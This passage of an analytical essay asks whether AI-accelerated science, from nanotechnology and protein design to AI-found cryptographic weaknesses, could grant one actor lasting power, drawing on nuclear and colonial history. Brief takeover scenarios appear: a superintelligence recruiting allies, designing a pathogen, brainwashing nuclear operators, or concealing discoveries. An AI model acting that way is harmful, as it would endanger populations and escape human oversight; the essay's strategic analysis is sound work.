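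Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that a superintelligence would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. By contrast, better thinking might have produced the gene-editing technique CRISPR decades earlier. It uses part of the bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s, but another 25 years passed before anyone realised that it could edit genes in general.

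Amodei guesses that AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. A fixed delay would explain why he treats these two cases differently, even though both rates are at least 100 times the normal one. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so each line of research takes a minimum time, but AI could pursue a huge number of lines at once. The first year or two might produce few results, and then a great many might arrive together.

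If so, Amodei's account gives much more reason to doubt Cotra's date than to doubt her general expectation that AI will transform technology. He also thinks copying a human mind into a computer is almost certainly possible but will probably take longer than his 5 to 10 years, so he doesn't assume that powerful AI would quickly build anything physics allows.

His numbers are guesses, as he says, and they are about biology. Animals take months to grow and it takes years to see whether a drug works in patients, while the reactions in mechanosynthesis are over almost at once. The slow work at CBN is making the tool molecules, preparing the surfaces and operating a microscope at 4 kelvin. Robots and better equipment might speed all of this up a lot. Each round of experiments might therefore be shorter in nanotechnology than in medicine, but nanotechnology might need more rounds, because biologists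 begin with cells that already work and decades of data about them.

### What AI has done in science

AI's most impressive results in 2026 came in mathematics, which requires no laboratory. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists several. AI produced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how far quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones, in a form that the program Lean can check. It also produced a proof that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for flowing fluids, with an added outside force, can break down in a finite time. Because programs like Lean check every step of a suitably written proof, an AI can discard thousands of failed attempts without waiting for a person to check them.

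Mathematics resembles the thinking part of the 30-year project because it requires no experiments. These proofs are strong evidence that AI can do original thinking that experts had tried and failed to do, so the case for delay should no longer rest on the idea that AI merely repeats what people know. They don't show that the other 12 years would get any shorter, except where better mathematics leads to better simulations. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, expect that AI progress could accelerate further, but they caution that superintelligence would not be omnipotent and might not be able to reshape matter with nanobots.

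AI has made protein design and the analysis of laboratory data much faster, but a laboratory still has to make and measure the samples. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Anthropic's Claude models designed small proteins that latch onto chosen targets, which is how many modern drugs work. Designing one from scratch has usually taken engineers months for each target. In one set-up, Claude had 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, equivalent to about 260 chips running throughout. It also relied on existing open-source design programs. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* adds that Claude interpreted two sets of raw files from a contract laboratory in 23 and 19 minutes. It put the purity of a compound at 96.4 per cent, compared with the laboratory's own figure of 96.33.

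Automated laboratories could also speed up that part. Scientific American describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments in protein production and sent them to robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston. GPT-5 analysed each batch of results and proposed the next experiments in about an hour. The project used the cell's protein-making machinery in a test tube, so nobody had to put DNA into living cells and wait for them to grow. This is an example of the quicker tests that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. But the robots were mixing liquids by a method that already worked. For a mechanosynthesis laboratory, somebody would first have to build robots that could do what CBN's chemists and microscope operators do.

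Choosing experiments well can save as much time as running them faster. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI does this in AI research. AI models and 24 human experts were given eight problems, with at least two experts trying each one. The model or expert chose the experiments, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran them on a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each problem (95 per cent range 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

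If AI could choose physical experiments that well, the 12 years of experiments in the 30-year project would fall to about five. Two more doublings would cut them to 16 months. This is the best support in recent evidence for a forecast like Cotra's. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems for their quick, clear feedback, and scoring a solution usually took less than ten minutes. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half or more, though with so few problems this could be chance. The quality of the models' final results has also doubled only every 14.6 months, much more slowly than their efficiency.

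The models were worse than the best human experts at telling real improvements from chance, a weakness that would matter in a laboratory. The experts first measured how much their results varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. If each test took a week and the instrument was unreliable, it might waste months following up a false result.

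Jaffe and Sherburn also found no new inventions, meaning components missing from the published literature, in 540 of the models' final solutions. The human experts' solutions had none either. The problems probably didn't call for inventions, so the result is weak evidence that AI can only recombine old ideas and couldn't invent a molecular machine.

Another of their tests bears more directly on the claim that thought can replace experiments. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, since a researcher who can predict a result accurately doesn't need to run the experiment. The models' error has fallen fairly steadily since OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024. They have now closed half the gap between a naive guess, that each score will match the previous one, and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will close 90 per cent of the gap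 by about October 2030. However, the models could see the results of earlier experiments in the same series, so they could replace some tests only after others had supplied the data, as would probably be the case in physical engineering.

TasteVal doesn't measure how well AI chooses which problems to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' verdict 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers and 50 per cent for guessing. Experts can be wrong, so agreement with them is an imperfect measure of judgement. Still, a project that picked the wrong route to a nanofactory could lose years, even if it ran the right experiments for that route.

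### Estimating one technology at a time

Results from mathematics and AI research can't provide a date for nanotechnology, because each technology has its own mixture of thought and experiment. In July 2026, Denain and Ho of Epoch AI proposed working out the mixture for particular technologies, in three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. Fix some assumptions about the AI, such as how many copies there are, how fast they work and what physical equipment they control.
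3. Work out the time or the resources that such an AI would need for the job.

The researcher would then vary the assumptions and see how the answer changes. One version might assume a large number of AIs that match people in ability and speed, and the next might assume they work 100 times faster. Denain and Ho think this would be more useful than forecasting economic growth, because someone could estimate that AI would make the world economy 100 times larger and still not know whether anyone had built nanotechnology.

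To address the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would think of, Denain and Ho suggest starting with an easier case, a billion AIs that are each as good as the best human experts. If these could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If they couldn't, smarter AIs might still succeed, but we would know which step needs something better than human expertise, and people could argue about that step instead of about intelligence in general.

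Denain and Ho could think of only one public example of such work, Damon Binder's study of fast-copying solar power, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*. Binder fixed the goal, assumed plentiful robot labour, and calculated the materials, energy and manufacturing time for each component to reach his doubling time of weeks.

Binder's calculations include several delays that intelligence can't remove. Refining copper takes about a week because using a stronger current to speed it up would make the metal grow in branching spikes. A solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. But a good designer can avoid some other delays. Silicon carbide would make the best switches for the power converters, but its crystals grow too slowly, so Binder uses ordinary silicon and accepts a magnetic core 2.7 times as heavy. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point that a clever engineer looks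 for a way round a slow step. There may not always be one, though, as every attempt to replace the energy-intensive process for producing titanium has failed.

Binder estimates how fast the system could grow once it exists, but not how soon AI could develop it. He allows for "decades of engineering advances" without saying how many years AI would need to make them. Some of the necessary tests may be slow. His batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, and researchers have shown only that it lasts for hundreds of hours. Unless they find a reliable way to age it faster, the test will take a year. Binder has therefore answered the question of resources in Epoch AI's third step, but not that of development time.

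A rough version of the same exercise for nanotechnology can start from Freitas and Merkle's plan for making diamond and the tools to work it, which has 65 reaction sequences. Suppose each sequence needs ten rounds of making, testing and improving a tool, and each round takes two weeks. One laboratory working through the sequences in turn would need 25 years. If the sequences were independent, 65 laboratories could finish in 20 weeks. If they fell into ten stages, each dependent on the one before, the work would take nearly four years however many laboratories there were. In that case, an AI that needed three rounds per sequence instead of ten could finish in 14 months.

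All these numbers except the 65 are invented, but they show that Cotra's "year or two" isn't absurd for the chemistry alone. That pace would require dozens of laboratories that are ready when the AI starts, and an AI that needs very few rounds. Somebody would still have to turn the reactions into parts, the parts into machines and the machines into a factory that can copy itself, and each stage would need rounds of its own. Five to ten years is easier to defend than one or two, and the work could take much longer if there turn out to be many stages or if early designs fail in ways that are hard to trace.

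## Technologies nobody has yet described

Forecasters can estimate how long a nanofactory would take to build because Drexler described one, but for a technology nobody has thought of, their only evidence is history. People have repeatedly failed to foresee inventions that became very important within their grandchildren's lifetimes. Today's lists of nanofactories, drone swarms and engineered viruses therefore probably omit some of the technologies AI will find, perhaps including the most important.

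It is hard to dispute that some future technologies will surprise us, but they would be a source of power only if they came soon after AI takes over research and favoured whoever develops them first.

### What people could have listed in 1925

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists major developments from 1925 to 2025 and describes a scenario in which they all arrive within ten years. At that pace, about 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. By 1925, somebody had already built, patented or described a surprising number of the items, so the list is not simply a record of what people at the time failed to foresee.

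| Item on the list | What existed by the end of 1925 |
|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Armies had used poison gas since 1915 |
| Drones | The US Army had flown a pilotless flying bomb in 1918 |
| Radar | Christian Hülsmeyer had patented a ship detector that used radio echoes in 1904 |
| Jet aircraft | Maxime Guillaume had patented a jet engine in 1921 |
| Atomic bomb | H. G. Wells had put "atomic bombs" in a novel of 1914 |
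| Transistor | Julius Lilienfeld had just applied for a patent on a similar device |

Some items were impossible to predict, such as DNA fingerprinting before biologists knew that genes consist of DNA, or stealth aircraft before radar existed. But the ideas for most of the weapons were already in print, and hardly anyone could tell that they would work.

Those ideas appeared alongside many bad ones. In 1924, British newspapers were excited about an inventor's death ray. In 1935, the Air Ministry asked Robert Watson-Watt, a radio engineer, whether a radio beam could disable an aircraft or its crew. His assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that such a beam would need far too much power, and the two men proposed using radio to find aircraft instead. By the time war broke out in 1939, Britain had a chain of radar stations.

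If the next century's decisive technologies are also mostly ideas that somebody has published and everybody else has ignored, an AI could find them without imagining anything new. It would only have to be better than people at telling feasible ideas, like radar, from infeasible ones, like death rays. Sometimes a calculation is enough, as it was for Wilkins, but often somebody has to do an experiment.

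### Whether the past rate carries over

The atomic bomb was a shock partly because nuclear fuel holds so much energy. If every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235 splits, it releases about 20 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. Known physics doesn't allow another jump of that size. Einstein's equation E = mc² limits any fuel to about 1,100 times the energy per kilogram that uranium releases. The only known way to reach that limit is to use antimatter, which takes far more energy to make than it returns.

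In 1925, physicists had not discovered the neutron and had no good theory of what holds a nucleus together. Today's theories account for nearly everything that matter does under ordinary conditions, so an AI is less likely than physicists were then to find a new force or a huge new store of energy. But it could still find new combinations of known effects. Gene editing and smartphones needed no new fundamental physics, and inventors show no sign of running out of such combinations.

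How soon a surprise would come depends on how much AI speeds up the relevant field. Suppose that, at the ordinary pace, r unforeseen technologies a century give their first owner a large advantage, and that AI makes progress s times faster. The expected number in t years is

N = r × s × t / 100

and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−N). If r is 2 and AI produces a century of progress in ten years, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the chance within the first two years is 33 per cent. But that is an average over all fields. If the technologies that matter are physical ones, and research on them only doubles in speed, the chance falls to 8 per cent.

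The value of r here is made up. Counting famous inventions would be a poor way to estimate the real value, because people remember the cases in which the experts were wrong.

### Rutherford's moonshine

The most famous of those cases is that of Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. Today in Science History quotes him saying in Leicester on 11 September 1933 that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming "these atoms" was "talking moonshine". Twelve years later, the United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs.

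Rutherford's point was narrower than the story suggests. *advent calendar 23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, explains that he was discussing reactions set off by the proton beam of a new accelerator. Getting energy that way would be about as efficient as making antimatter at CERN to use as fuel, so he was right about those reactions. *MARSH OF SCIENCE* (1933), in New Zealand's Evening Star, soon dropped the qualification, reducing the speech to a few lines that said the hope of getting energy by splitting the atom had been "proved to be moonshine" by experiments.

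Rutherford lacked a better trigger. The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in The Times and soon afterwards thought of a chain reaction. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If each reaction released more than one neutron, the process would keep itself going. Szilard didn't know which element would do this. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the answer by accident in December 1938, when they split uranium.

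Nuclear energy is a poor example of a technology that nobody had imagined. *THE POWER OF THE ATOM*, a newspaper report from 1923, describes hopes that the atom might "do all our work" and mentions that its energy could destroy the world. It also reports that Rutherford was doubtful. This is good evidence that a leading expert can be too pessimistic about a technology people have already described, which supports Drexler's side at least as much as it supports the argument for technologies nobody has yet described.

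### Two weapons that never worked

Edward Teller, who helped to invent the hydrogen bomb, made the opposite mistake. In the 1980s, he promoted an X-ray laser that physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory were developing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shield the United States from Soviet missiles. A nuclear bomb would explode in space, surrounded by as many as 50 lasers. Each laser would fire a beam of X-rays at a missile just before the explosion destroyed the laser.

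In December 1983, Teller wrote to Reagan's science adviser that the X-ray laser weapon was entering its engineering phase. But the measuring instruments in the underground nuclear tests had glowed under the radiation, making the beam look brighter than it was. Better instruments later showed a much weaker beam, and by 1992 the government had given up on the weapon. Livermore did demonstrate an X-ray laser in the laboratory in 1984, but nobody managed to turn the effect into a weapon.

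The project still affected world politics. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but the talks collapsed because Reagan would not confine research on his missile shield to the laboratory. Mitre warns that with AGI, too, what rival governments believe it can do may matter as much as what it can do, and that a mistaken belief could provoke a pre-emptive attack.

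The hafnium bomb would have used energy stored in a form of hafnium whose nucleus stays in an excited state with a half-life of 31 years. A gram of it holds as much energy as about 300 kilograms of TNT. In 1999, Carl Collins of the University of Texas at Dallas and his colleagues reported that X-rays from a dental machine made it release this energy about 4 per cent faster. If a stronger trigger could release it all at once, a hand grenade might have the force of a large bomb. In 2001, a team from three US national laboratories tried a far more intense X-ray beam and found no effect, but the Pentagon kept funding the idea for a few years.

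Nuclear energy in 1933 looked much like hafnium in 1999. Physicists knew the energy was there but had no practical way to release it, so nobody could have told from the energy alone which idea would succeed. Repeating the experiments was much more informative. When news of fission reached the United States in January 1939, several laboratories reproduced it within weeks, but another team that looked for the hafnium effect with better equipment did not find it.

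Like the rockets and satellites that Epoch AI cites, these three cases can't provide a success rate. Suppose experts dismiss 100 proposals and five of them later work. The experts were right 95 per cent of the time, but historians will write about the five mistakes, and hardly anyone will write about the other 95 proposals. The X-ray laser and the hafnium bomb are unrepresentative too, since people remember them for the money spent on them and the quarrels over them.

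A fairer test uses a list of predictions made in advance. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright checked the list in 2002 and found that fewer than half had arrived in time, though about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct. Ideas that experts dismiss presumably succeed much less often, but their success rate would be hard to measure because most of them left no record.

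### Who gained from past surprises

The atomic bomb concentrated power because it needed rare materials and enormous factories. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and eighty years later only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The transistor spread more widely, as Bell Labs invented it in 1947 and was licensing it to dozens of companies within a few years. Britain, Germany, the United States and other countries all developed radar separately in the 1930s, so no country had a monopoly on it when the Second World War began.

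Public-key cryptography lets two people exchange secret messages without first meeting to agree on a key. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked it out between 1970 and 1974 and kept it secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976. GCHQ's lead of a few years brought Britain no obvious power. Its publication gave ordinary people a degree of privacy that only governments had had before.

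An unexpected technology, then, doesn't usually leave one owner in charge, though one exception as large as the atomic bomb would be enough to do so. Much seems to depend on whether exploiting the discovery requires something scarce, and on how soon other people can work it out. AI could make discoveries either more or less exclusive. A company whose AI invents something has less reason to publish than a university scientist does. But if several companies have similarly capable AIs trained on the same scientific literature, those AIs may well make the same discoveries at about the same time.

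### What AI found in cryptography

In 2026, AI began to make unexpected discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. These discoveries could matter to national power.

The first to attract wide attention was an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that even a quantum computer could not forge. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a much better attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000. The attack used a symmetry that nobody had exploited before in HAWK's lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. For a small version of HAWK, this cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack,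 and nobody was using HAWK yet. The researcher who supervised the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices.

The same model sped up the best attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. The improved attack is still far from practical and doesn't work on the full cipher. At first the model would not try, writing that such a well-studied cipher had nothing easy to find. It came up with the key idea only after a researcher pushed it repeatedly, so an AI can evidently dismiss a problem too early, just as people do.

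On 30 November, Anthropic published further results on lattices, including a new quantum attack on problems like those behind two of the newest US standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, found that the attack would take vastly more computing than older attacks that are already impractical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few. The reviewers expected the attack to improve but advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards. Other results in the same collection strengthened the case for less structured lattices.

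A separate discovery affects cryptography in current use. On 2 December, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other federal agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed it to them. The agencies judged that it did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to immediately speed up their move to newer cryptography. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, quotes a cryptographer who called such a warning "quite rare".

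Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, interpreted the NSA's message as disagreeing with the government's reassurance. The two messages may be compatible, since a flaw that doesn't endanger bank customers could still matter to a network whose data must stay secret for decades.

Britain confirmed the discovery the next day. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse of the National Cyber Security Centre called it new and valid, and agreed that there was no immediate threat. He had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and called it a matter for "the domain of national security", which leaves open whether a well-equipped government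 could use it.

On 5 December, the companies identified themselves as OpenAI and Anthropic. They explained in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and don't affect the newer US standards, which rest on different principles. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had planned to move their own systems to the newer standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that nobody has revealed which standards are affected, or whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely.

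### Power from thought alone

These discoveries needed computers but no new machines, materials or laboratories. A government that could secretly read its rivals' messages, or forge the signatures on their software updates, would gain power from a piece of mathematics. The December discovery makes a sudden advantage of this kind plausible, though the public evidence doesn't show that it would let anyone read those messages or forge those signatures.

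It is harder to believe that only one developer would have such a technology. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other. They may not have found the same ones, and without the dates outsiders cannot tell how long the first company was ahead. Even a few weeks might be enough to steal a great deal. Still, the case is a reason not to assume that the leading project would be decades ahead of everyone else, and Anthropic and OpenAI warn that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

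Defenders also had a warning and replacement methods to switch to. Cryptographers had spent years preparing the replacements because they feared quantum computers, and Whitehouse estimates that the new methods already protect about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that there "could not be a better time" for AI to get good at breaking codes, unless it breaks all of the replacements too. Having them ready was partly luck. The warning also can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded to decrypt later, and it came only because the companies chose to tell the government, which a hostile state or an AI with plans of its own would not have done.

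A cipher is an unusually good target for pure thought. Its designers publish every detail, so an AI can know everything about it, and any flaw is there from the start. Finding the flaw is often most of the work of breaking the cipher. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green explains that anyone can check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the key. Less complete attacks take longer to check, even though they are also mathematics. The model found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident it was right.

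A physical technology has no such shortcut. The X-ray laser's designers needed an underground nuclear explosion for each full test, and still got misleading readings from their instruments. An AI that thought of an entirely new machine would need the same rounds of building and testing as for a nanofactory, but without decades of earlier calculations to start from. It would then need factories to make the machine in quantity, whereas copying a program costs almost nothing.

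An unforeseen technology that one owner can get quickly tends to be harder to keep exclusive. AI may very soon discover technologies that take only thought to find, but rivals with similar AI can discover them too. If a technology needs rare materials or huge factories, its owner might stay ahead for longer, but development would take more time and give rivals more chance to notice. The most worrying exception is a brief advantage that lets its owner take something of lasting value. For example, reading a rival's encrypted traffic for a few weeks might be enough to steal its best AI models.

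## When a technological lead becomes lasting power

Stolen AI models would prolong a brief advantage, but the thief would still be a long way from permanent control. A new technology gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage only if four conditions hold:

1. The holder's lead lasts longer than it takes to produce and deploy the technology.
2. Rivals can't copy or counter it in that time.
3. It defeats whatever the rivals would use to retaliate.
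4. The holder is willing to use it.

If the lead is L, building enough of the technology takes B, and using it takes U, the first condition is

L > B + U

A two-year lead is ample for a weapon that takes six months to build and a month to use, but too short if the factories alone take three years. Machines that copied themselves in days could make the build time very short, which is why they appear in so many of these arguments.

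Organisations may change more slowly than machines. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, includes a chapter by the political scientist James Fearon. He points out that a brilliant idea for a drone swarm still needs factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions, and thousands more before an army can fight with it. People with conflicting interests make those decisions, and a cleverer adviser doesn't remove the conflict. Robots might replace the factory workers, but somebody would still have to decide who pays and who gives the orders.

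Under pimpale's test, an actor has lasting power if it could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. A country that wins a war and then withdraws fails this test, because the loser can start again. Several countries might pass it without fighting, through a treaty. If they ran a joint AI project and could punish anyone who broke away, their collective leadership would have a decisive advantage.

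### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union did in August 1949, so the American lead was just over four years. For most of that time, the United States had very few bombs. The official figures below come from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* and were secret until 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The last column gives higher numbers from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard collection of historical statistics.

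| Year | Official stockpile | Built that year | Gartner's stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 235 |

The US Air Force would also have had trouble using its atomic bombs. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of the monopoly years, reports that only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them until mid-1948. A team of 39 people needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the teams together could prepare two a day, so the 50 bombs of 1948 would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force late that year, he ordered a practice attack. No crew succeeded, and half of the 303 bombing runs would have missed by more than three kilometres.

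In May 1949, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that even an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, explains that the war plan adopted that December was based on this finding. The planners expected to lose most of Western Europe, bomb the Soviet Union from a distance and then fight their way back onto the continent, as the Allies had done against Germany. By the official count, the United States did not have 70 bombs until about the last year of its monopoly. So L was four years, B was more than three, and U would probably have been several more years.

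However, B was partly a choice. The United States built only four bombs in 1947, when it was at peace and had no plan to attack anyone. A government determined to exploit the monopoly would have built them faster and trained its crews sooner, and might have come closer to meeting the first condition than these figures suggest.

The Soviet Union could also retaliate without a bomb of its own. It had about 175 divisions, while the Western powers could field about ten to defend Western Europe. American planners thought the Red Army could overrun continental Europe in six months, and some thought it would need only two. If the United States had attacked Moscow with atomic bombs, it would probably have lost its allies.

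The Americans also did not know how long their lead would last. Stalin ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and spies were already supplying him with American secrets. Holloway notes that the first Soviet test came 20 months later than Stalin's government had planned, but several years earlier than the CIA thought probable.

American leaders were also unwilling to attack. According to Gentile, the idea of preventive war was widespread, but its supporters tended to speak of it cryptically because it violated a powerful national ideal of never striking first. Truman told his defence secretary that he prayed he would never have to use the bomb again, but that he would if necessary. In *Nuclear Monopoly*, Quester sets out the argument for attacking anyway, which is that a war fought with a few primitive atomic bombs might have prevented a later one in which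 both sides used hydrogen bombs. The restraint looks wise now because the later war never came, though nobody in 1948 could have been sure of that.

The US nuclear monopoly still had some value. The Soviet Union gave up its request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew its troops from Iran and accepted defeat over the Berlin blockade. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes part of this caution to fear of the bomb, but says there is little direct evidence of what Soviet leaders were thinking during the Berlin crisis. The bomb also made Stalin more stubborn in negotiations, because he feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure.

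The United States failed to meet all four conditions, so we can't tell from its experience which one mattered most. That experience is good evidence that being the only owner of a terrifying weapon doesn't automatically bring domination, but much weaker evidence about an owner who could produce the weapon in weeks and had no scruples about using it.

### The Spanish conquests

The Spanish conquests offer better support for the view that a small technological lead can bring total domination. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses, and by 1521 he had destroyed the Aztec capital. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a country with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

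Steel swords, armour and horses let small groups of Spaniards survive battles against much larger armies. But Cortés also had powerful local allies, above all the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men, and he escaped to Tlaxcala to recover. When he came back to besiege the city in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local troops.

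Disease also did much to help the Spanish conquer Mexico and Peru. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the capital's population, including the new emperor, before the siege began. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous Inca emperor a few years before Pizarro arrived, and his sons had fought a civil war over the throne. Pizarro also recruited allies among peoples who resented Inca rule, but an independent Inca state still held out in the mountains until 1572.

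Events in Chile suggest what might have happened without such help. The Mapuche faced the same Spanish horses and steel. They killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, in 1553, learned to fight on horseback and later drove the Spaniards out of their towns south of the Biobío river. Most of that land stayed independent until the Chilean army occupied it in the nineteenth century. The Mapuche had time to copy and counter the invaders' technology, as the second condition implies.

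A superintelligence might not need luck to gain allies or spread disease. It might recruit people by paying or persuading them, exploit a quarrel between governments, and design a pathogen instead of carrying one by accident. This makes the conquests more relevant to AI, but weaker support for the idea that superior machines are enough, because the AI would be winning through politics and biology.

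The third condition also barely applied in the Americas. The Aztecs and the Incas could not attack Spain, so Cortés and Pizarro risked only their own expeditions. A government that tried to conquer a nuclear power would risk its own cities.

### Why a few surviving weapons are enough

A country has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive any attack to do unacceptable damage in return. To achieve this, countries hide missiles in submarines, move them around on trucks or protect them in hardened silos. As long as both sides have a secure second strike, attacking first is suicidal.

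Before nuclear weapons, an invader had to beat a country's army before it could destroy its cities, but a nuclear power can destroy an enemy's cities even while its own army is losing. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons make North Korea quite secure against invasion, even though it has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 per cent of America's, and a tiny economy compared with either. He compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may therefore win even if it is weaker.

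To defeat this kind of deterrent, a new technology would have to be almost perfect at destroying the weapons before launch, blocking the launch order, or stopping the weapons from reaching their targets. pimpale adds that the attacker could also build shelters good enough for its population to survive the retaliation.

"Almost perfectly" is a severe requirement. If an attacker has to destroy n weapons and has a chance p of destroying each, the chance that none survives is

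pⁿ

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 300 weapons has only a 5 per cent chance of destroying them all, and on average three survive. Even at 99.9 per cent, the chance that at least one survives is about one in four. These figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. But one hidden flaw in the attacker's plan could leave many weapons intact at once, and a flaw shared by all the defender's systems could make complete success more likely.

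Strategists disagree about how much an attacker gains from being able to destroy only part of a rival's nuclear arsenal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said most academics think it hardly matters whether an attacker could destroy 90 per cent of a rival's weapons, because the other 10 per cent would be devastating. US policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that being able to limit the damage makes American threats more credible. If US policy is right about this, AI could shift power between nuclear states long before it made a perfect attack possible.

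### Whether AI could undermine deterrence

In their 2025 Foreign Affairs essay, *The end of mutual assured destruction?*, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, concluded that nuclear deterrence would probably survive AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, they said that better sensors and analysis would help an attacker, but defenders would respond with decoys, jamming and better hiding places. The attacker would have to find every target at the same moment, and could never rehearse the attack on the real ones. During parts of the Cold War, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines better than most people realise, but never well enough for a disarming strike.

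Lalwani also asked what a president would do if told that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president might not believe it, and attacking would risk millions of American lives if the system were wrong. This is a strong argument about human leaders, and it is stronger if the attack depends on an exotic technology, because new machines usually fail the first few times and this one would have to work perfectly in its first real use.

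Fearon reaches the same conclusion, but he is more impatient with the debate. He describes an exchange in which someone answers every proposed defence by imagining another power for the AI. If a country disconnects its nuclear command system from all outside networks, the AI brainwashes the people who run it. If missile defences become perfect, the country delivers its bombs some other way, and the AI detects those bombs too. He argues that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, nobody can plan for it, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research immediately. He suggests starting with what no intelligence could do, such as predict which of several plans a general will follow if the general decides by tossing a coin in private.

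Fearon's complaint is fair when people add new powers only to rescue an argument. But being hard to discuss doesn't make unknown technologies less likely, and his estimates mainly cover technologies he can describe.

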